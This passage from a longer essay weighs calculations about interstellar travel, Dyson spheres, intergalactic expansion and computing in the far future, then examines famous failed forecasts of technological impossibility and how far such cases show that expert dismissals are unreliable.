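The German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner reached a similar conclusion in 1962 from the power an engine can produce for its mass. A photon rocket accelerating at one g needs about 3 billion watts per kilogram of ship. Von Hoerner saw no hope that nuclear reactors driving ion engines could match even the power-to-mass ratio of ordinary chemical rockets. He also dismissed collecting fuel on the way, the idea behind the interstellar ramjet, because it would take a funnel 100 kilometres wide. Bad UFOs quotes him as concluding that space travel "even in the most distant future"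 would be confined to our own planetary system.

The proofs do not show that all space travel is impossible, because a ship that accelerates for decades needs far less power than one that must get close to light speed within a year or two. Bad UFOs defends Purcell and von Hoerner but concedes that their case does not rule out journeys lasting thousands of years.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who signed his notes JMC (1977), complained that the supposed refutations picked photon rockets because they keep the mass ratio low, and then objected to the power that photon rockets need. A slower exhaust needs more propellant but gives more thrust for the same power. If the engineers vary the exhaust speed in the best way, the time to cover a distance s and stop is about

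(6s²/(p ln k))^(1/3),

where p is the power per kilogram and k the mass ratio. With a mass ratio of 10 and 1,000 watts per kilogram, reaching Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, would take about 500 years. With one watt per kilogram it would take 5,000. In a later note, JMC (1979) called slow travel of this kind "one we can be sure will work", which is too confident. The formula says nothing about keeping a reactor running, or a crew alive, for centuries.

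Dyson had earlier worked on Orion, a project to propel ships with nuclear bombs. He thought Purcell had correctly ruled out round trips to the stars lasting about ten years, and asked what slower ships could do. His better design would explode 300,000 one-ton bombs behind a 100,000-ton ship, for a mass ratio of 4 and a speed of 10,000 kilometres a second. It would reach Alpha Centauri in about 130 years. That time assumes the ship uses all its bombs to speed up, so colonists who wanted to stop would have to travel at half the speed. Dyson expected the first voyages in about 200 years, when the economy would be a thousand times larger if it grew 4% a year. The bomb calculations were an argument that the ship was feasible, but the date depended entirely on the growth forecast.

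### Sails pushed by lasers

Purcell's remaining assumption was that the ship carries its own propellant. With a laser sail, the laser stays at home and pushes a thin mirror with light, so the rocket equation does not apply. This circumvents the mass-ratio constraint, but the ship still needs power. A beam of power P pushes a perfect mirror with a force of only 2P/c, so accelerating one ton at one g takes 1.5 trillion watts.

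Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a promised $100 million, therefore planned to send probes weighing a few grams past Alpha Centauri. Lasers on the ground would accelerate each probe to a fifth of the speed of light, and it would reach the star system about 20 years later. In the ideal case, a 100-gigawatt beam would bring a two-gram craft to that speed in about three minutes.

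By then the craft would be more than five million kilometres away. Diffraction spreads a laser beam, so keeping the light on a sail four metres wide at that distance takes an array of lasers more than a kilometre across. The lasers must all stay in phase despite turbulence in the air above them. The sail also has to stay centred in the beam, and it would burn up if it absorbed more than a tiny fraction of the light.

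Dust is a danger for the rest of the journey. At a fifth of light speed, a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide hits with about two joules of energy, and the sail would be thinner than the grain. A probe could turn edge-on so that fewer grains hit it, but its electronics would still need protection.

There is also no laser at the other end to slow the probe down. Starshot's probe would take pictures as it flew past, moving fast enough to cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 40 minutes. The physicist Robert Forward proposed in 1984 that a large sail could release its outer ring, which would reflect the laser light back onto the inner part and brake it, but the laser would have to hit its target from light years away. Other researchers have suggested braking with starlight or with a magnetic field that drags on the thin gas between the stars. Starlight is too weak to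 stop a probe moving as fast as Starshot's, though, and the magnetic equipment would weigh far more than a few grams.

In 2010 sunlight pushed the sail of Japan's IKAROS spacecraft through space, and in 2025 researchers at the California Institute of Technology measured the force of a laser on a membrane 50 nanometres thick. Nobody has built the laser array or a sail that could survive its beam. By 2025 Starshot was on hold, after spending only a small part of the promised money.

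## How far can calculations about stars and the far future be trusted?

Starshot's laser would have used 100 gigawatts, and the Sun gives off about four million billion times as much. Since 1960, physicists have calculated how a civilisation might capture all of the Sun's power, send machines to other galaxies and go on thinking after the stars burn out. Nobody can test such plans by building them, but later work has overturned some of them, one within two years.

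### Capturing a star's output

Freeman Dyson, who later designed the bomb-driven starship, started this line of work with a one-page report, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). He estimated that people used at most 10¹³ watts, while the Sun's output is 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Industry that grew by 1% a year would expand by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years, so a civilisation could outgrow its planet quickly by astronomical standards. He suggested using Jupiter as building material, which would make a layer two to three metres thick if spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance. Taking it apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.

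Dyson wanted to find aliens rather than plan construction. A civilisation that uses all of its star's light must release all that power as heat, so its star would look like a huge dark object at 200 to 300 K, glowing in the infrared. Astronomers have since searched 250,000 sources recorded by an infrared satellite and found only a few candidates, all ambiguous.

The heat argument follows from conservation of energy and is very secure. The case for a solid shell is much less secure. If the shell does not rotate, the Sun's gravity compresses it with a stress of GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the shell's density and r its radius. For steel at the Earth's distance, this is about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, roughly a thousand times what the strongest steels can bear, and making the shell thicker does not reduce it. A swarm avoids this stress because each collector orbits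 by itself. The SETI Institute (2018) quotes Dyson's description of a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits, although his report does use the word "shell". According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he called the whole idea "a little joke" in 2008.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that one solar system has enough energy and material to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, using a Dyson swarm for power. They described their method as exploratory engineering, and assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that they can automate any task they can perform.

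Armstrong and Sandberg would build their swarm from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, amounts to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or half a millimetre of iron. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, which power machines that mine the planet and launch material into orbit. There the material is made into more collectors, which send power back. They assumed that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of this power lifts material, that half the material is usable, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. With those figures, one square kilometre of collectors can launch the material for about 670 more in five years, so about six rounds would produce enough to surround the Sun. In their own simulation, the process took 31 years.

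Most of these inputs have little effect on the result because the growth is exponential. If each round produced only a tenth as much, the job would still take only about 45 years. But the growth cannot continue if Mercury overheats. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, most of it in the last four years. If the machinery released a tenth of that as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach more than 4,000 K to radiate it away in time, well above the boiling point of iron, about 3,100 K. At 700 K, roughly the present daytime maximum, radiating the same heat would take more than 5,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a worry but do not calculate it. A delay of a few thousand years would matter little to a project that lasts billions of years.

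In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's plan, each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid, copy itself and build factories. They had no design for this machine, but they pointed out that an acorn weighing about a gram can build a tree, and that a gram of DNA can store about 10²¹ bits. As an upper limit on the machine's mass, they used a 500-tonne self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

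Fixed electromagnetic guns near the Sun would launch the probes, which therefore need rockets only to stop. The rocket equation still applies to stopping, and it determines how heavy the probes are:

| Braking rocket | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Probe mass at launch, 30-gram payload | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
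| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time for the swarm to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Same, with a 500-tonne payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The probes also have to survive dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing just over a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that any larger grain would destroy the probe. The number of probes that must be launched for one to arrive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the farthest galaxies this is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg raised to 40.

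They considered dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design, because small errors in either have large effects. They assumed the fission rocket gets 90% of the energy in its fuel. If it got only 50%, the 35-tonne probe would have to weigh more than 3,000 tonnes. Ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies from 31 to about 10¹⁵. They thought so much dust might confine probes to our local group of galaxies, but their own formula gives a longer range, since a galaxy a tenth as far away as the farthest would still need only about 31 probes.

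The calculation also leaves out radioactive decay. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years. At half the speed of light, a probe takes two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, and by then less than a fifth of its uranium remains, even though time passes more slowly on board. The fusion rocket burns tritium, whose half-life is 12 years, but designers could replace it with helium-3, which is stable and yields about as much energy. Uranium-235 has no simple substitute, so the fission design fails for most of the galaxies in its column of the table.

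The cross-section is doubtful too. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed one square centimetre, but 35 tonnes of solid uranium that narrow would be 18 kilometres long. With a more practical face of one square metre, their dust figures imply about 500 grenade-like impacts on the longest trips, so the probe would need a good shield. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) adds that a fast craft picks up electric charge, so magnetic fields in space can turn it or push it off course.

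None of this makes the journey impossible, since far more energy is available than it needs. Even the 500-tonne payload would need at most 11,400 years of sunlight. But the heavier probes need fuel as well as energy, and the 500-tonne fission version would use about 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium, more than 40,000 times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. Spare energy also cannot make up for a replicator that fails to work after billions of years in space. The whole plan depends on the replicator, and the only evidence that anyone could make one is an analogy with seeds and cells, which have never had to last so long.

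Armstrong and Sandberg were mainly interested in why we see no aliens. They calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. This makes the absence of aliens more surprising only if civilisations are common. Two replies question whether we should be surprised, without disputing the engineering. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* suggests that civilisations appear much more often as the universe ages, so we may be early. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that we know too little about the origin of life to be surprised.

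### What expansion puts out of reach

The number of galaxies in the table is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Galaxies now more than about 16 billion light years away are receding so fast that nothing launched today, even light, will ever reach them. A probe travelling at half the speed of light could reach only galaxies now within about 4 billion light years, and at 99% of light speed the limit is about 13 billion.

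The expansion of the universe separates groups of galaxies, but gravity holds each group together. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) reports that our local group will be completely isolated in about 100 billion years. It estimates that a supercluster, a large collection of neighbouring groups, contains about 3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of matter, and that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach 70,000 times as much. Stars make up less than 1% of this matter. Most of it is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use.

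They also asked whether a civilisation could bring distant matter home before the expansion of the universe carried it out of reach. This would require burning some of the matter as fuel to move the rest. Even with perfect rockets and colonists travelling at almost the speed of light, only about 8% of the reachable mass would arrive, though that is about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. If dark matter and thin gas cannot serve as fuel, about 100 times less would arrive.

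This limit, unlike the second law, depends on a measured quantity that nobody can explain, the acceleration of the universe's expansion. Cosmologists attribute it to dark energy, and the usual forecast assumes that dark energy's density stays constant. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes a confusing number of alternatives with very different futures. In 2025 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy has been weakening. If it faded away, probes could eventually reach galaxies that the table excludes.

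### The Bussard ramjet

In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would collect its fuel on the way. A magnetic field would funnel interstellar hydrogen into a fusion reactor, which would expel the products as exhaust. Such a ship could keep accelerating at one g and get so close to the speed of light that time on board would slow dramatically. Centauri Dreams' *A Brief Window* gives the figures that excited people in the 1960s: a crew could reach the centre of our galaxy in 21 years of their own time, and the Andromeda galaxy in 28.

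The scoop has to be enormous because interstellar space typically contains only about one proton per cubic centimetre, and fusing hydrogen converts only 0.7% of its mass into energy. The physicist Peter Schattschneider calculates that each square kilometre of scoop would then provide at most about one newton of thrust. A 1,100-tonne ship needs 11 million newtons to accelerate at one g, so its scoop would need a radius of about 1,800 kilometres.

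Bussard did not say what shape the magnetic field should have. Fishback (1968) worked out a shape in an MIT undergraduate thesis, *Relativistic Interstellar Space Flight*, and found new problems. Protons spiral along the field lines towards the reactor, where the field is strongest. As the field strengthens, more of each proton's forward motion turns into sideways motion. If the field is too strong, the proton stops and bounces back out, which slows the ship. If it is too weak, the proton's spiral is too wide for the reactor's mouth. Fusion adds so little momentum that, at 70% of light speed, one proton that bounces straight back cancels the thrust from nearly 300 that fuse.

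Fishback also calculated that the forces on the magnets increase with the ship's speed, so above some speed the structure breaks unless the ship accelerates more gently. He found that a ship made with a very strong steel could keep accelerating at one g until its clocks ran about 70 times slower than Earth's. But he made optimistic assumptions throughout, and in 1971 Anthony Martin found numerical errors in his work. Schattschneider's limit for the same steel is 74% of light speed, where clocks run only 1.5 times slower. With graphene, the strongest known material, they would run about 11 times slower, which is not enough to reach the galactic centre in a lifetime.

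The funnel's length is an even bigger problem. Protons follow the field lines only if the field changes gradually, so a wide funnel must also be very long. A funnel 200 kilometres long collects protons from a radius of just 2 kilometres, and the length grows with the square of the radius. Schattschneider and Albert Jackson published this result in 2021. *Science fiction revisited* (2021), from Schattschneider's university, gives the funnel a width of almost 4,000 kilometres and a length of 150 million kilometres, about the distance from Earth to the Sun. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) accepts their conclusion but mistakenly gives the length as the width.

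The case for the ramjet failed because of closer engineering analysis, not new data. Astronomers did not find less hydrogen than Bussard expected, and the reaction he wanted to use does power the Sun. But he had specified what the funnel should do without designing it, much as Drexler did with some parts of his factory. The reactor had no design either. Fishback assumed it worked perfectly, but in 1975 Daniel Whitmire calculated that it would have to be 1,000 kilometres long, because protons fuse so slowly, or about 20 metres long with carbon as a catalyst.

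*Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) reports a consensus that the original ramjet is probably unrealistic. It lists variants that avoid some of the problems, such as ones with fuel pellets laid along the route in advance or a laser at home powering the ship. A magnetic brake uses the same drag that was a problem for the ramjet to slow a ship down.

### Could life think for ever?

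In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) concluded that life in a universe that expands and cools for ever could survive indefinitely on a finite supply of energy.

Freeman Dyson supposed that life could move into new kinds of bodies and that a colder creature would live more slowly. At temperature T, its rate of thought and the energy each thought uses are both proportional to T, so it uses power proportional to T². The most heat such a body can radiate is proportional to T³, which falls faster than T² as the creature cools. Below some temperature, a creature that is always awake therefore produces heat faster than it can lose it.

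Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, staying awake for a share of the time proportional to its temperature T. Its average rate of thought is then proportional to T² and its average power to T³. If T falls with time t as t^(−3/8), the total amount of thought is proportional to the integral of t^(−3/4), which grows without limit, while the total energy used is proportional to the integral of t^(−9/8), which is finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as ours could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

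He was open about his assumptions. He assumed that the laws of physics do not change, and he had good evidence for this from a natural nuclear reactor in Gabon. The composition of its two-billion-year-old waste showed that nuclear forces could not have changed by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. He also assumed that protons never decay, which experiments had not settled. He used a simple model of the universe in which gravity gradually slows the expansion, and he admitted to a "philosophical bias" in favour of a universe that expands for ever.

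In 1998 two teams measuring distant supernovae found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. An accelerating universe has a horizon, and quantum theory predicts that the horizon gives off faint radiation. If dark energy is constant, this radiation would keep the universe at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K or above. Each thought would then need a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply would allow only a finite number of thoughts. Signals also cannot cross the horizon, which undermines a second claim of Dyson's, that civilisations could keep exchanging radio messages across the growing distances. He had said in an interview that "you never need lose touch with your neighbours".

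Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that life could not be eternal even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A creature made of a fixed number of particles has discrete energy levels. When its thermal energy is far below the gap between the lowest two, it settles into the lowest level and can no longer think. It also needs an alarm clock to wake it from each hibernation, and they argued that the clock would use up energy.

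Dyson accepted this objection for digital life but not for analogue life, according to the summary of his reply in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). He argued that a cloud of charged dust, for example, could spread out as it cooled, which would bring its energy levels closer together. He accepted that even this would fail if the acceleration continued.

Most of the problems with Dyson's calculation therefore came from new data. His algebra was sound, and the model of the universe he chose was reasonable in 1979. If dark energy does fade away, the temperature floor will disappear too, and the dispute about digital and analogue life will become important again.

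### Waiting for a colder universe

The universe can still cool a long way before it reaches the temperature floor. The cosmic background radiation, left over from the Big Bang, is now at about 3 K and will reach the floor in about 1.4 trillion years. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, and it applies even to reversible computers when they correct errors. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a joule saved until the universe reaches its lowest temperature would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule spent today. At that rate, the mass of the Earth, converted into energy, would power more computation then than the observable universe could today.

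They proposed this as a reason why we see no aliens, and called it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Advanced civilisations might have taken control of large regions long ago and then gone quiet until the universe is cold enough.

Their own calculations gave a much smaller benefit for any practical computer. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate the heat from one erasure. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects rather than heat would cause most errors. Their more realistic civilisation would work at 10⁻⁸ K and multiply its computation by about 300 million.

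Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected to the argument's basic logic. Bennett invented reversible computing, and Hanson is the economist who criticised Drexler. Erasing a bit requires kT ln 2 of energy only if its entropy goes into a body already in equilibrium at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the entropy must go into the background radiation, but it can go elsewhere.

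Bennett and colleagues first built a simple model in which waiting does help. A computer fills a memory tape with random bits from its errors. It runs on an ideal battery, which stores energy that can do work but cannot absorb entropy. The only place to put the entropy is a very large heat bath that slowly cools. The same battery can erase more bits when the bath is colder.

But the universe is full of things that are not in equilibrium with one another and can absorb entropy. Take two bodies, one hot and one cold. An engine between them can produce work from the flow of heat, and that work can move entropy from the memory tape into the colder body. This can continue until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits the computer can erase is

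(S_max − S)/(k ln 2),

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max the most they can have with the same total energy. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in this formula. With a litre of water at 350 K and another at 290 K, an ideal machine could erase about 4 × 10²⁴ bits. If the water stayed perfectly insulated, the number would be the same in a trillion years.

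A civilisation uses up negentropy, the difference between its present entropy and the maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that other resources could be used for erasure, but thought that these would usually take work to create. Bennett and colleagues say that Sandberg's group treated all of a system's energy as if it could do useful work, when only part of it can. Finding this mistake in reasoning required no new observations.

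Waiting starts to matter only after a civilisation has used up all these differences and everything it controls is at one temperature, T_R. It can then still use the difference between its own matter and the colder background at temperature T. If its matter has heat capacity C, it can erase

(C/(k ln 2)) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

bits before the two temperatures are equal. With matter at 300 K, waiting for the background to fall from 3 K to 1.5 K roughly doubles this number. A civilisation that does not wait gets the smaller number and then almost nothing more. If it runs its engine again each time the background cools slightly, each run erases a number of bits proportional to the square of the temperature drop. Halving the drop doubles the number of runs but cuts the yield of each to a quarter, so the total shrinks towards zero as the runs become more frequent.

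Even then, the civilisation would not have to wait at first. It could build a large insulated box, empty except for background radiation, and put its entropy there. Because it controls the box, it could reverse the process later without losing anything. It could keep building boxes until it had used all the matter it could reach. It would gain by waiting only after that, when it had to release entropy into radiation it could not control.

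Part of the original claim survives. In the simple model, a civilisation that has used everything else should save its last store of heat for the coldest era, and the number of bits it can then erase is still proportional to 1/T. Releasing heat into the background today is still wasteful. But a careful civilisation can compute now without reducing what it can do later, so it has no thermodynamic reason to sleep. Bennett and colleagues were cautious about even the surviving part, because their model treats the background radiation as an unlimited bath. Real background radiation also thins out as it cools, and they were unsure whether waiting would help at all given this thinning.

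Their analysis also weakens aestivation as an explanation for the empty sky. Matter at a single temperature is useless in a universe that never cools, but in ours it can provide walls for boxes or store heat for later. The falling temperature is therefore another reason to expand early and control as much matter as possible, even matter that is cold and inert.

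## What does the record show beyond its famous blunders?

People who distrust claims about what technology cannot do usually cite a few spectacular mistakes. Arthur C. Clarke collected many of them in *Profiles of the Future* and sorted them into two kinds. The first is a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. A website reprinted his chapter on it as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). Its companion, *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), covers the second, a failure of imagination, in which the forecaster reasons correctly but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

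Clarke called Bickerton's and Campbell's errors failures of nerve because the rocket pioneers had already published the right calculations. His example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within half a century of Comte's death, astronomers were working it out from the colours in starlight.

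Only a failure of nerve can be detected at the time. An editor in 1941 could have checked Campbell's paper against Goddard's, but the discovery that would refute Comte had not yet been made in 1835.

Clarke also applied his first category, failure of nerve, too broadly. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told the Senate that an accurate 3,000-mile missile was "impossible for many years". Clarke called the American neglect of such missiles the greatest failure of nerve in history. But Bush's claim was about timing, and it was arguably correct, since the Soviet Union first flew such a missile twelve years later, in 1957.

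### Newcomb on flying machines

In September 1901, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that the first successful flying machine would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". He based this on how weight grows with size, and developed the argument in an essay that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

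The essay, in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), compares two machines of the same design, one twice as large in every dimension. The larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. A toy that could lift a button would therefore be unable to lift itself if it were built large enough.

This is correct if both machines fly at the same speed. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. With the same ratio of lift to drag, it then needs about 11 times the power, or 1.4 times as much per kilogram, which better engines could supply.

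Newcomb knew that speed could make up for a small wing. He estimated that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, but he thought nobody could land safely at that speed. The Wrights used five times the wing area and flew at an airspeed of about 50 feet a second.

He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a designer could combine many small wings instead of enlarging one. He wrote that his scaling law applied only to machines "on the same model". Yet he treated this limit on enlarging a single design as a limit on every aircraft, and concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

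*The Beginning of Human Flight* (Wright, 1916) reports that the longest of the four flights on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, too short to cover a long distance. In 1911, after Harry Atwood had flown between St. Louis and New York in stages, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* could fairly quote Newcomb's conclusion about long-distance flight as mistaken.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, made a similar mistake a few years after the Wrights' success. Since the power needed rises with the cube of speed, he calculated that going from 40 to 100 miles an hour would take 470 horsepower instead of 30. In 1912 a French racing plane passed 100 miles an hour with 140 horsepower, because its designers had reduced the drag. Pickering's claim about cost, that only the very rich could afford to fly the Atlantic, was roughly right until the 1950s.

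### Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Physicists at the time split atoms by firing charged particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right that this method could not supply power, but he went too far in ruling out all others.

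The physicist Leo Szilard soon thought of another way to release nuclear energy. A reaction that needs one neutron and releases two can spread by itself. He did not know of an element that would react this way, and chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. Clarke calls Rutherford's mistake a failure of imagination.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, recounts how Enrico Fermi reacted in 1939 to the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium. His first answer was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and then put the chance at 10 percent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

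The website's question is what physical argument Fermi could have had for such a low figure. He lacked a crucial measurement, the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Within months, he, Szilard and their colleagues found that it was about two. Success was still uncertain, because a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one further fission on average. In Fermi's first large test, in 1941, that average was 0.87. He got it above 1 in December 1942, with purer materials and a better arrangement. Fermi had estimated the odds on an unmeasured quantity and had not claimed to know a limit or a date.

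Wilbur Wright was wrong only about timing. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes his 1908 Paris speech, in which he confessed to telling his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". In the summer of 1901, their glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, measured lift for themselves and flew in 1903.

### What the four cases can prove

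The philosopher Toby Ord used the cases in *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. He argued that when leading scientists firmly dismiss a technology, people should doubt that it will work but not stake their survival on the scientists being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, had earlier used the same cases to argue that even the people building a technology may think it is decades away shortly before it works. He concluded that there will be no unmistakable warning before general-purpose AI arrives.

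Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agreed with much of this but thought the cases were weaker evidence than they seemed. Rutherford's remark irritated Szilard and led him to look for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the prediction partly caused its own failure. Rutherford may also have been hiding his real opinion because he feared a weapon. If Fermi meant a 10% chance, he may have been well calibrated, since one in ten events given that chance should happen. We know of Wright's forecast only from his own account seven years later, and he may have been embellishing it or recalling a moment of frustration.

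Michael Aird also objected to using nuclear weapons as an example more widely. Hiroshima surprised the public largely because governments had kept the work secret, while AI research in 2020 was fairly open.

Readers disputed several of these points. One replied that if a dismissal can provoke the discovery it dismisses, technology is even harder to predict. Another argued that it makes little difference whether an expert estimates badly or calls a 10% chance "remote", because the listener is misled either way. Aird answered that the difference matters when someone can ask for a number, as Rabi did. On secrecy, a reader pointed out that the openness of AI research matters most when the decisive advances come.

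Aird's best objection was that the authors probably chose these cases because they were failures. Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident denials. If 1% were wrong, there would be about ten failures, and an author who wanted four could find them. The author could also find four if 99% were wrong, so the four examples are almost no evidence of which rate is right. Four denials drawn at random would be much more informative, because the chance that all four were wrong would be 96% at the higher rate and one in 100 million at the lower.

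A reader replied that even hand-picked examples are evidence if the set they come from is small. If there have been 100 important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of important technologies did so. This is a fair argument for Ord's advice, because a risk of a few percent is far too high when survival is at stake. It does not support Clarke's First Law, under which a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong".

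### Forgotten verdicts and forgotten designs

Correct judgments that something is impossible rarely become famous. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual-motion machines and proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. All four judgments have held, although mathematicians did not finish proving the geometry problems impossible until 1882, and physicists did not formulate the second law of thermodynamics until the 1850s.

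Newcomb also correctly judged some proposals unworkable. In 1901 he defended the scientists who had ridiculed a government attempt to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite. In his 1903 essay he also dismissed a proposed balloon that would float because its thin shell contained no air.

A short calculation supports him. For the balloon to float, the shell must weigh less than the air it displaces, so an aluminium sphere can be only about 1/6,750 as thick as its radius. A thin sphere buckles at a pressure of about

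1.2E(t/r)²,

where E is the material's stiffness, t the shell's thickness and r its radius. For the aluminium sphere this is less than 2% of atmospheric pressure, and even a perfect diamond one would fail at about a sixth. Engineers have since proposed layered walls that might be stiff enough, but nobody has built a vacuum balloon that floats.

Few people remember the designs and forecasts that came to nothing. The United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft between 1946 and 1961, and none flew on nuclear power. In an article from around 1970, Clarke wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001, and that people could breed a much more intelligent servant animal, perhaps from chimpanzees, within a few decades. The same article describes a home console with a screen and keyboard for reading newspapers from all over the world, the kind of prediction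 his admirers quote.

A sound design can also look like a failure for a long time. Charles Babbage never finished his mechanical calculators, and Clarke blamed the machine tools of the day. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a calculator that Babbage had designed in the 1840s. It worked, even though the builders made its parts no more precisely than workshops of his time could have. So money and management may have mattered more than tools.

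Failed designs are harder to count than failed limits. One working machine refutes a claimed limit, but a design proposed without a date can stay unbuilt for centuries without anyone proving it wrong.

### Scoring a whole list

A fairer test is to score every forecast on a list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, discusses one such test. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% were.

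The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, direct satellite broadcasts and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and a cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser thinks they meant that this share would come true. For a separate list of "less likely" innovations, they would accept odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or chances of about 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave each of the main hundred a chance above 83%. If he is right, they were hugely overconfident. But many of the forecasts were vague, and without another set from 1967 for comparison, it is hard to know whether 45% was a poor result. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong later organised a similar assessment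 of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and the assessors judged more than half of them false.

Neither exercise tests reasoning about physical limits. Each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts was that something would exist by 2000, so a possible technology that arrived late, or that nobody wanted, counts as a miss. Nuclear excavation, for instance, was possible, since an American test in 1962 had dug a crater about 100 metres deep, but fallout made it unacceptable. The closest the book came to claims about limits was a list of ten "radical possibilities" that Kahn and Wiener did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever", and Albright's panel did not score those.

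### The cases by kind of argument

Without a scored sample of claims about limits, the best available record is a collection of individual cases. The tables below sort 63 of them by what each argument relied on, even where its author drew a wider conclusion. Limits marked "circumvented" still hold.

**Law-based limits**

| Date | Claim | Outcome | Cause of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Carnot's limit on heat engines | Holds | – |
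| 1873 | Abbe's limit on focused light | Circumvented | Spot size did not determine the finest printable pattern |
| 1920 | Betz's 59.3% for wind turbines | Wrong by about 1% | Simplified the pressure behind the rotor |
| 1936 | Turing's proof about halting | Holds | – |
| 1948 | Shannon's limit on communication | Holds | – |
| c. 1949 | Von Neumann: every logical operation releases about kT | Wrong | Only erasure has to release heat |
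| 1960 | Dyson: a civilisation using all its star's light glows in the infrared | Untested | – |
| 1961 | Landauer limit | Circumvented in small tests | Does not cover reversible operations |
| 1961 | Shockley and Queisser's limit on solar cells | Circumvented | Covers one junction |
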